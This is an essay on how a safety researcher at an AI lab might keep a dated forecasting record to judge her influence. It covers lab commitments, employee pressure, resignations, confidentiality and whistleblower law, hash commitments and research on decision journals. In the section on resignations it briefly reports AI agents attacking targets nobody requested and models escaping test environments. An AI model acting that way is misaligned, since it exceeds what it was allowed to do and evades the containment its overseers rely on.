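In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024, both team leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time", American Bazaar reported.

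The promise seemed like a big win for the people who wanted this research. It specified an amount and a period, which made it more specific than most corporate promises, but it would still have failed Marr's test for a resolution rule. OpenAI did not say how much of the 20% the team would get each year. If it had spread the total evenly, the team would have received about a fifth of it in ten months, but OpenAI could have given it far less and still claimed to be on schedule. Only insiders could see how much the team received. The total was also based on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would not grow as the company bought more.

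Marr could add a delivery stage to her forecasts for promises like this one. It would fall between adoption and survival, when the people who won the argument receive the money, staff or computers. A member of the team could have forecast how much computing power the team would have by the end of 2023, then logged each request and the answer. The log would also have helped that person judge whether to stay for the fourth year's share.

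It is harder to say how much the promise depended on insiders. Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, were senior figures at OpenAI, and Sutskever was also a co-founder and board member. If even they could not keep the team going for a year, Marr should not assume that a promise to her team would be safer. But one team's closure can't show how often this happens, and its leaders' departures may have helped cause the closure as well as resulting from the same disagreements.

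### OpenAI and political spending

The best evidence of pressure from ordinary employees comes from OpenAI in 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). An employee told the news site Transformer that staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's links to the group and pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify them at a tense meeting in May.

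On 1 June, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had not donated to any super PACs, did not direct Leading the Future, and was not represented by any outside political group. 80,000 Hours credits current employees with "prompting meaningful clarifications and commitments" from the company.

The timing fits the idea that the meeting prompted OpenAI's statement, and the employee described staff asking there for roughly what they got. But OpenAI wrote only that "there have been questions", without saying whose. Journalists were asking about the same links, and Lehane gave several of them similar answers, so the company might have published something without the meeting. A note written before the meeting on whether a statement was already being prepared would help show whether the meeting made a difference.

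OpenAI also gave up little by making the statement. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* pointed out that the statement left out Lehane's part in advising on the group's creation. The head of an affiliated organisation had told Transformer's reporters in May that OpenAI was one of its four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had provided any funding. The statement reassured some employees, and a researcher pointed out that they could now show it to congressional staff. But if Marr had forecast that OpenAI would give something up, she would have to mark the statement "no".

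A change in OpenAI's lobbying is more impressive. Employees had expressed disappointment that it supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks, OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill. Transformer reported the sequence but did not show that the employees caused it. OpenAI was also promoting the use of state laws as a model for federal ones, which would have given it another reason to back a state bill it found acceptable.

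Some staff kept looking for influence elsewhere. In July, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to a super PAC set up partly to oppose Leading the Future. This was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given to the other side.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay, from November to January, is at least six weeks and is meant to give staff time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) also reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical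 employees from capabilities work to safety-related projects.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Eli Lifland, 2026) reports a model estimate from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group's forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low.

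Both views can be right. A six-week delay at Anthropic may delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days, because Anthropic's other research continues and so does its rivals' work. If an employee argued for the delay and thinks there is a 10% chance that Anthropic would have started in November without her, her expected effect is about four days of Anthropic's schedule (0.10 × 42 days), but only five to seven hours of delay to dangerous capabilities (0.10 × 2 or 3 days). Neither figure includes the benefit of better security, which may have been the main reason for the delay. She therefore needs to write down in advance which effect she is trying to have.

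In the same announcement, Anthropic said it will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. This measure is less conspicuous but may do more. Lifland predicts that keeping it up throughout the period when AI is rapidly automating AI research would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so the second is not independent support for the first.

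In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei and several other co-founders signed it. Because Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the same letter as his staff, the signatures can't show who persuaded whom.

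Anthropic's promise to pause was in force for 29 months, and the company never paused under it. Nine months after dropping the promise, it voluntarily delayed a training run, though nobody can yet say whether the delay will last as long as planned or what Anthropic will do with the time. An employee who had spent years defending the policy's wording might have had less influence on the company's behaviour than she thought.

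### Influence by leaving

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote in a post that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. By then, his post had more than 115 million views.

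Other resignations had carried similar warnings. Mrinank Sharma, for example, left Anthropic's safety staff in February, warning that the "world is in peril" (Semafor, *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that Coxon's case differed in that two senior Anthropic employees publicly agreed with parts of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

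If the public would have paid much less attention without these endorsements, some of the credit belongs to people who stayed. The timing also helped Coxon, because AI agents from several labs had broken into real companies' systems that summer. Someone who resigned with the same words a year earlier might have reached a small fraction of his audience.

Getting attention, like getting onto an agenda, is an early stage of influence, and the later stages are harder to trace to Coxon. On 12 September, within a week of Coxon's post, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to employees'. His two reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident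 involving the AI company Hugging Face.

Both developments came before Coxon resigned, as did Anthropic's support for the employees' letter. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some evaluations that summer, after their models escaped from test environments. But a chief executive has reasons not to credit a critic who has just quit, so Amodei's explanation doesn't rule out Coxon's influence. The most useful evidence would be an early draft of the essay. If a draft from the day before the resignation already contained the promise about evaluators, Coxon could have changed its timing or emphasis but not the decision to make it. If Amodei added the promise two days later, Coxon's claim would be much stronger.

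The training delay is even harder to credit to him. Twelve weeks passed between his resignation and Amodei's announcement, and in that time the White House persuaded AI companies to sign a voluntary safety accord, which could also have contributed to the delay.

One smaller effect is much clearer. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August and meant to explain why at some point. On 11 September he wrote that Coxon's resignation that week had made him want to say more immediately. This is Benton's own account of why he took a specific action, given within days. It shows that Coxon brought his public explanation forward, but not by how long.

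Leaving a lab can also lead to a different kind of influence. 80,000 Hours refers to "dozens of examples" of current and former lab employees who have used their position to shape AI, and gives three from OpenAI. One is the pressure over political spending. The other two are people who left. Jade Leung is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. Their later work may have depended on what they learned at OpenAI, so their time there could deserve some of the credit. But for someone deciding whether to stay, their cases support leaving at the right moment at least as much as they support staying.

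### What leavers and stayers say

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) still gives the company "a great deal of credit" and praises its safety research, its work on regulation, the outside evaluators and the training delay.

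He believes that other effects make the total hard to justify. In his view, Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and its distrust of competitors and China has made cooperation harder. He says an insider might not see this because keeping Anthropic ahead looks like a duty if its competitors are irresponsible. An employee who came to trust those competitors more would have to accept that her own work was less justified than she had thought.

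Zarkesh writes that he did not appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. His testimony is useful because he has less to gain from it than a critic who had never worked there, and because he still admires many of his colleagues. But his later view is not necessarily more accurate. He spent the three months after leaving in hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, AI safety researchers and journalists, who have biases too. Someone who has given up a good job also has a reason to conclude that leaving was right.

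If Zarkesh had recorded in 2024 what he expected Anthropic to do when safety and competition conflicted, he could compare its later decisions with that forecast. A run of decisions worse than he had predicted would be evidence against his old view. If the company did roughly what he had expected, the change would be in how he judged the same conduct.

Benton's reasons depend less on any one company's character. He thinks competition pushes every leading lab to underinvest in safety, and he doubts that politicians will restrain AI while people outside the labs can't see what is happening inside them. He was about to join METR to help show that independent checks are possible. That work also depends on insiders, since METR's evaluators need a lab to let them in. The day after he wrote, Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators that companies should admit.

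Bengio has appealed to safety staff to leave the labs, and no junior employee has argued as prominently for staying. Carlsmith's defence of joining Anthropic comes close, but he wrote it before he started. Hubinger and Marks show that staff can be blunt in public while still employed, though the posts Nolan quotes warn about AI rather than argue for staying at a lab.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gives the fullest defence of working from inside in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a careful company can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist, because others copy its good practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When a candidate has chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice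 after a few candidates have done so.

This mechanism is plausible and unusually specific. Rivals want the same scarce researchers, so they have a reason to match whatever attracts them. But Amodei doesn't list practices, companies and dates, and he is judging the success of his own strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about the practice's importance. He also objects that Anthropic's effort to stay in front draws rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race on safety.

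Anthropic could test the mechanism fairly easily. Before announcing a new practice, it could forecast how many of five named rivals will adopt it within a year, and how many would if no candidate mentioned it. It could then record what candidates told those rivals and when the rivals acted. A recruiter at one of the rivals could add the most valuable evidence by saying whether anyone there was already planning the change.

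### Why the public cases mislead

People who leave a lab can speak more freely than those who stay because they no longer depend on the company for pay, access or their colleagues' goodwill. They are also more likely to have lost arguments, since researchers who keep winning them have less reason to resign. Resignation letters therefore describe a disproportionate number of failed attempts to change the lab.

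Many people who stay at labs can't describe their successes. If Marr persuades an executive to cancel a risky release, the release may itself be a secret, and the executive would resent her telling a newspaper that he nearly went ahead. Companies also tend to announce changes without naming who argued for them. Amodei wrote that "we" had decided to delay training, which could mean that one founder had the idea or that a dozen researchers had pushed for it for a year. Even former employees such as Vendrov leave out the meetings where a company decides its plans.

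Campaigners and advisers distort the picture in the other direction when they collect success stories. 80,000 Hours lists dozens of examples but doesn't say how many attempts failed. If each of the 1,300 people who signed the July letter had tried to change one thing at a lab, 36 successes would be less than 3% of the attempts. This figure is only illustrative, because some of the examples involve former employees, many successes are secret, and nobody knows how many attempts the signatories have made.

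The success rate that published cases suggest depends on who reports them, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose insiders make 100 attempts to change a lab and 20 succeed, a true success rate of 20%. If the public hears about half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, it learns of 10 successes and 8 failures, an apparent success rate of 56%. If it hears about a tenth of the successes and half of the failures, it learns of 2 successes and 40 failures, an apparent rate of 5%.

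### What base rate can Marr use?

These four cases are well known partly because the changes were adopted, so they can't show how often attempts lead to adoption. They are slightly more useful for estimating how often adopted changes survive.

| Change | Twelve months later | By early December 2026 | Public link to employees below the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause (September 2023) | In force | Removed after 29 months | None to a named person |
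| OpenAI's promise of computing power (July 2023) | Team dissolved | Ended after about 10 months | Weak, since the team's leaders were senior |
| OpenAI's statement on political groups (June 2026) | Not yet known | Six months old, with no announced reversal | One employee's account of a meeting |
| Anthropic's training delay (announced November 2026) | Not yet known | Under way | A letter that executives also signed |

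Of the two promises old enough to judge, one lasted a year and neither lasted thirty months. If Marr treats every one-year survival rate as equally likely beforehand, one success in two leaves a 90% chance that the true rate is between 14% and 86%. Her own guess of 40% is within that range, but so are most other guesses. The range is also valid only if the two cases are typical, and broken promises probably attract more coverage than kept ones.

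The cases help more with improving her forecasts than with supplying a number. She might reasonably lower her estimate of the chance that the procedure survives two or three years, since both of the older promises became harder to keep as competition increased. She could also forecast separately whether executives will add exceptions to the procedure and whether they will keep giving it the staff and computing power it needs.

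To estimate the chance that a proposal will be adopted, she would do better to start with her own lab's record than with any set of famous cases. If she can find ten past proposals that would have delayed a release, including those nobody answered, she can use their success rate. Her colleagues may not remember the failures, so she should look for them in old agendas and planning documents that she already has permission to read.

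## May an employee keep such a record?

Marr's entry of 1 March mentions an unreleased model, the length of a security test and the date of an executives' meeting, all of which her lab would probably consider confidential. She can usually keep a private record of what she expects and how confident she is, but she can't copy the lab's confidential information into it, and leaving that information out takes some care. The rules below are general, mostly from US and California law, and are not legal advice. Marr's contract may be stricter, so she should see an employment lawyer before she writes much down.

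### What belongs to the lab

New employees at technology companies usually sign a confidentiality and invention agreement. It typically forbids them to use or share the company's non-public information outside their work, gives the company ownership of what they create there, and requires them to return everything when they leave. Section 2870 of California's Labor Code limits the ownership clause. An employer can't claim an invention that an employee made entirely on her own time, without its equipment or trade secrets, unless the invention relates to its business or results from her work. The exception would protect a cookery app that Marr wrote at weekends, but probably not a new way of testing models.

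A forecast isn't an invention, and Marr has a fair claim to own a notebook that she bought and filled at home. But owning it doesn't entitle her to reveal any lab secrets it contains. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Release plans and unpublished test results can qualify, even if Marr writes them down from memory.

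Marr has much less control over anything she keeps on a work laptop. Company policies usually let the employer read, copy or delete files on it, including one called "personal". If she writes there about whether to resign, the lab may read the file, and she may lose access to it on the day she gives notice.

Collecting proof is the riskiest thing she could do. If she photographed the minutes of the 12 April meeting to show that the executives discussed her four-day test, she would be taking a company document, whatever her motive. She can read the minutes at work, if she has permission, and record only her conclusion, such as "evidence seen, probability raised to 72%".

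When she leaves, the lab will probably ask her to return or delete anything that contains its information, including copies on her own devices, and perhaps to confirm in writing that she has done so. If a lawsuit is likely, deleting notes can amount to destroying evidence, so she needs legal advice before she returns or deletes anything. She should also read any new agreement closely. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

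Labs sue over what departing staff know. xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets in a case involving a former xAI engineer. A judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct, so it should not reassure an engineer who has copied files.

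### Which disclosures the law protects

Federal law protects some disclosures of trade secrets. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833 (GovInfo, *§ 1833. Exceptions to prohibitions*), nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The section also covers court filings under seal, and someone who sues her employer for retaliation may give the secret to her own lawyer. Employers must give notice of this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, so Marr can probably find it in hers.

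The immunity applies to trade-secret law, and its wording does not mention claims for breach of contract. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* notes that it also does not excuse breaking into systems to get the material. Nor would it cover Marr if she showed her lawyer a release plan merely to ask whether her diary is a good idea, because she would not be reporting a suspected violation.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, goes further for some lab employees. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, a developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from making certain reports, and may not retaliate against her for making them. She can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists,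 outside evaluators or friends.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects all employees who report violations of SB 53, but protects only "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken the law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Marr tests models for dangerous abilities, so she is probably covered, though LawAI considers the boundary unclear. An engineer on a training team who noticed the same danger might not be. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the definition of covered employees as too narrow.

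The danger also has to be very large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets the threshold at a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Testing models late does not obviously create a risk that large. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Marr's lab had promised in its framework to finish the tests before it set a release date, breaking that promise could be a violation she may report.

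When Sayidali and colleagues surveyed the proposals in August 2026, there was no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI employees. They consider Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act the strongest proposal. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors.

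Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Two weeks later, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress. Lawmakers often finish the defence bill in December, so Marr should check whether the final text includes the amendment.

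In the European Union, the answer depends largely on national employment law. An EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. Another directive allows people to reveal a trade secret to expose misconduct or illegal activity if they act to protect the public interest. Marr would also have to consider data protection law, because notes about named colleagues are personal data and the exemption for purely personal activities may not cover a diary about work.

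All of these laws protect telling particular people about particular things. When Marr writes that she gives her proposal a 35% chance, she reports no violation or danger, and she tells nobody. If she later makes a protected report, the law may cover what she includes in it, but not the other entries in her notebook.

Her record could still help her if the lab punished her for reporting a concern. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections, and she disputes the reason it gave. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. A dated note could show when an employee objected and to whom, but not why the lab dismissed her.

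### Brockman's journal

Marr can't count on keeping her notes out of a lawsuit. In a US federal case, each side can demand documents that are relevant and proportionate to the dispute, and can subpoena people who are not parties. Diaries have no general exemption. Confidential conversations with a lawyer to get legal advice are usually privileged, but handing a diary to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged.

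Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had to discuss his journal in open court. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Brockman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, of assuring him that OpenAI would remain a non-profit while they planned to make it for-profit. Musk received Brockman's personal files from 2017 through discovery, in which each side obtains the other's evidence.

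Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted Brockman's 2017 writings in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). In September 2017, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he wrote that he and a colleague could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because that would be a lie if they turned it into a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a public mission) three months later. He also wrote that Musk's story would "correctly" be that they had not been honest with him.

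The judge wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman intended to deceive Musk. OpenAI had asked her to reject the claims without a trial, so she had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Musk. She was deciding whether there was a real dispute to try, not whether Brockman had lied.

OpenAI replied the next day with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and accused Musk of cherry-picking. OpenAI says Brockman was considering Musk's demand that he commit to the non-profit on certain terms, and never accepted because he worried that doing so would be deceptive. Later in the November entry, Brockman drafts a more careful statement about fundraising and ranks a well-funded non-profit second among three options. But the judge's order also cites messages in which Brockman and Altman reassured Musk about the non-profit. The extra context makes OpenAI's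 reading of the journal plausible but doesn't settle what Musk was entitled to believe.

At the trial in Oakland, Musk's lawyer used the entries to suggest that Brockman knew a for-profit company would make him and Altman "liars", Local News Matters reported. Ars Technica's *OpenAI president forced to read his personal diary entries to jury* (2026) reported that Brockman testified he was not ashamed of the journal but found the experience "very painful". It also reported that the entries were a stream of consciousness rather than a straightforward log of what he did or felt.

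In May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never decided what the journal proved (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge had suggested that he might struggle on appeal because the date the time limit ran out was a question of fact (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

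### Candour when others may read it

Anyone who has followed the case will probably write more cautiously. A line like Brockman's about $1 billion belongs in Marr's starting statement, but she may leave it out for fear of a hostile lawyer.

The log of work that speeds up capabilities is even riskier to keep. After an accident, a lawyer for the victims could use a safety researcher's written statement that her software made the model more dangerous. Marr might therefore soften those entries while keeping a full account of her warnings, which would bias the record in her favour. I expect this to be a bigger problem than outright lying, because each omission would look like ordinary prudence.

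An employee can reduce the risk and still keep a useful record. To calculate a score, she needs only a probability, a date and a resolution rule, which are rarely embarrassing. She can state a motive as a fact ("about a third of my wealth is in the lab's shares") instead of thinking aloud about it. She should also make clear whose view each sentence records. OpenAI had to print some of Brockman's notes in purple to show that he was writing down what Musk had said.

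Some loss of candour is probably unavoidable. Marr could talk through her doubts with a friend instead of writing them down, as long as she leaves out the lab's secrets, but the friend could still have to testify about the conversation.

### Two versions of an entry

If the lab allows it, Marr can keep the full entry in an approved company system and a much barer one at home. For the attempt on 1 March, they might look like this:

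| In the company system | In her own notebook |
|---|---|
| The lab finishes the cyberattack test on the next model before it sets a release date | Decision 7: the order of two steps in a process |
| Three executives decide on 12 April | Senior people decide this spring |
| She proposes a four-day version of the test | I offer a cheaper option |
| 35% with the proposal, 15% without it | 35% and 15% |
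| "Yes" if the test log shows a complete run before the written decision | Rule filed at work under number 7 |

The notebook contains no technical detail and describes the decision only by type. But a rival who knew what Marr does could still guess from it that the lab planned a release that spring, so the lab might object even to this version.

The bare entry is also much harder for anyone else to check. Once Marr leaves, she will have a 35% and a "yes" but not the rule that connects them. Before she gives notice, she should score every entry that has come due. She should also ask in writing which parts of the record she may keep. The lab's lawyers can answer that, but they represent the lab, and if she asks them, the lab will learn that the record exists. Her own lawyer can first advise her on how to ask.

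### Proving the date without showing the forecast

Marr may one day want to convince a sceptic that she wrote "35%" before the executives met. She could email the entry to a friend in advance, but then the friend could read it. She could avoid this by sending the friend a cryptographic hash of the entry instead. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 64 characters, and changing one comma in the text produces a completely different string. The function is designed so that nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text, or find two texts with the same string.

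Marr computes:

c = H(r ‖ m)

Here m is the text of her entry, r is a long random string called a salt, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. Before 12 April, she sends only c to a third party who will record the date, such as a friend or a timestamping service. She keeps m and r. To prove later that she had made the forecast by that date, she reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the one the third party received.

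The salt prevents a colleague from guessing an entry and checking it against the hash. Suppose he knows that her entries always read "Decision 7, yes by 30 June", followed by a whole percentage. Only 101 entries are possible, so without a salt he could hash them all in an instant and see which one matches. With a random 256-bit salt, he would also have to guess the salt, which could be any of about 10<sup>77</sup> strings.

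She has to keep an exact copy of the text and the salt, because a stray space would make the check fail. If she keeps them only in the company system, she can't prove anything once she loses access. She can hash each field separately, with its own salt, and later reveal the probability without the names of the executives. But "35%" proves little unless she can also reveal what she was forecasting. Even with the hash, a judge can order her to produce the text. The lab may also have a rule against sending even a hash outside, so she should ask her lawyer about that too.

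A matching hash proves that the text existed by the date the third party received it, but not that Marr believed the forecast or that she hadn't already heard the answer from someone in the room.

A hash also doesn't prove that she made no other forecasts. She could submit two genuine hashes for every decision, one for a 5% forecast and the other for a 95% forecast, and later reveal only the one that came closer to the outcome. Her Brier score would be 0.0025, which is almost perfect, even if she knew nothing about the likely outcomes.

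To make this harder, she can number her entries and include the previous hash in each new one:

c<sub>n</sub> = H(c<sub>n−1</sub> ‖ r<sub>n</sub> ‖ m<sub>n</sub>)

Each hash now depends on all the earlier ones, so she can't remove a failed forecast from the middle of the series without changing every hash after it. If she lodges them all with one person, that person can also count them and ask about any whose forecasts she hasn't revealed. She could still keep a second series with somebody else, so before the first entry she can tell whoever will judge the record that only the hashes lodged with this one person count. The judge still won't learn about forecasts she made in her head and decided not to lodge.

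## Does keeping a record improve judgement, and when should it change a decision?

Marr can keep a dated record without taking the lab's secrets, but it will take time and she will have to pay a lawyer. To justify that, the record should either make her a better judge of her own influence or give her evidence that could change what she does next.

Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of decision journals, though experts recommend them. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Keeping A Decision Journal* quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who advised people to write down what they expect and why, because they later remember their decisions too favourably. The advice is sensible, but neither it nor Marr's own sense that the journal helps can replace a test. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly gave some doctors an exercise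 meant to counter bias in diagnosis. The doctors believed it worked, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

### Seeing one's own errors

Rereading old notes does seem to correct memory. Davies (1987), in *Reduction of hindsight bias by restoration of foresight perspective*, gave people back the notes they had used when they first made a judgement. This "all but eliminated" hindsight bias, according to Cipriano, Jiao and Gruca (2020), in *Can Investing Diaries Be Hazardous to Your Financial Health?*

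But people who know about their mistakes may still be just as confident. *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?* (Yang, Gaulin and Seegert, 2022) followed about 1,000 businesses in Utah, most of them small, for 13 months. Owners in the control group typically overestimated the next month's revenue growth by 5%, but the typical owner remembered making no error. Showing another, randomly chosen group of owners their actual errors every month did not reduce their overconfidence. In this group, the owners who blamed outside causes for their misses overestimated the most, a pattern that was not significant in the control group. Once owners could no longer misremember their forecasts, they seem to have stayed optimistic by blaming outside causes instead.

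Other studies found similar results. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2022), in *Rationalizing entrepreneurs’ forecasts*, ran trials with 7,463 American entrepreneurs and required some of them to review their past sales. Yang and colleagues describe this reminder as ineffective too. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, found lasting overconfidence among managers who received detailed, regular feedback. If Marr opens her record and finds three successes in ten attempts, she may likewise decide, perhaps correctly, that the executives were under unusual pressure from a rival.

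A third group of owners in Utah had more success. Once a month, Yang and colleagues asked them to explain what made their business unusual, turn the explanation into hypotheses, and test these against evidence. Owners who put more effort into explaining became less certain of their exact forecasts but overestimated their growth more. Those who put more effort into testing overestimated it less. The results are preliminary, and the economists measured effort crudely, by how much the owners wrote.

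The study closest to a trial of keeping a diary also suggests that writing out one's reasons can increase confidence. Cipriano and colleagues studied four small real-money markets, held between 1999 and 2002, in which traders bet on how much a film would earn in its first four weeks. As a class assignment, some traders had to write down a forecast and justify it before trading began. They then held more of the security that matched their forecast than other traders did. Similarly, in older experiments, people who explained why an event might happen came to think it more likely. The writers' returns hardly suffered, however. Even those who had forecast wrongly did worse than the other traders in only one of the four markets. The writers were not randomly chosen, and one written forecast is much less than a diary, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of keeping a journal for years.

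Marr can guard against both problems by adding two lines to each entry. The first gives the best reason to think her attempt will fail. The second names the outside cause she would be tempted to blame if it does, and a way to check it. If she expects to blame a rival's product launch, she can predict that the executives would accept the same proposal in a quieter month, then propose it again when that month comes. If they still refuse, the launch was probably not the reason.

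### Practice, training and review

The Good Judgment Project was a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments for US intelligence agencies. Chang, Chen and colleagues reported on its forecasters from 2011 to 2015 in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). Each year the forecasters chose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date, and they could see their scores and ranks. Some, picked at random, took less than an hour of training in subjects such as base rates and common biases, which improved their Brier scores by 6 to 11%.

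The evidence that practice helps is weaker. Having taken part in an earlier year did not by itself make forecasters significantly more accurate. Those who made more forecasts per question did better, but they may have been more motivated to begin with, or have used more recent news when they revised. In the final year, trained forecasters who said they had compared an event with similar past cases were especially accurate. Marr may therefore gain more from an hour learning to use base rates than from a year of keeping the record.

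Other people may help as well. Mellers and colleagues, who analysed the first two years of the tournament, found that working in teams improved both calibration and resolution. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples, covering 2,136 participants or teams, from studies of debriefs, which are structured discussions of a recent event such as a military exercise or an operation. The debriefs took about 18 minutes on average and improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations, or about 25%. The improvement was 21% when three studies with unusually large effects were excluded.

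Many of the studies did not assign people at random. The effect was also much larger when someone rated performance subjectively (1.07 standard deviations) than when researchers measured it objectively (0.58). Debriefs led by an impartial facilitator appeared three times as effective as those without one, but only two samples had no facilitator.

Marr can't apply the 25% to a private journal, because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded personal diaries. They counted a review as a debrief only if it drew on at least one source besides the person's own view, such as an observer or a video, and was meant for learning from a specific event rather than judging the person. Marr could come closer by reviewing one attempt each quarter with a trusted colleague and the test log. She should do that on a different day from any review of whether to stay at the lab, because if the colleague knows her job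 depends on the answer, he may become kinder and she may become defensive.

### Few cases and slow answers

A tournament forecaster can answer a hundred questions in nine months, and someone else announces the results. Marr makes twelve attempts in eighteen months, and her forecast that the new testing procedure will survive for a year may take thirty months to resolve. Even when she knows that the lab made a change, she and her colleagues can disagree about why.

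A dozen questions with unclear results are unlikely to improve Marr's judgement much if another year of tournament experience did not measurably improve people who had answered dozens with clear results. A better reason for her to keep the record is that it gives her evidence about her belief that she is an effective insider, which she would otherwise have to judge from memory.

### How far ten attempts should move her

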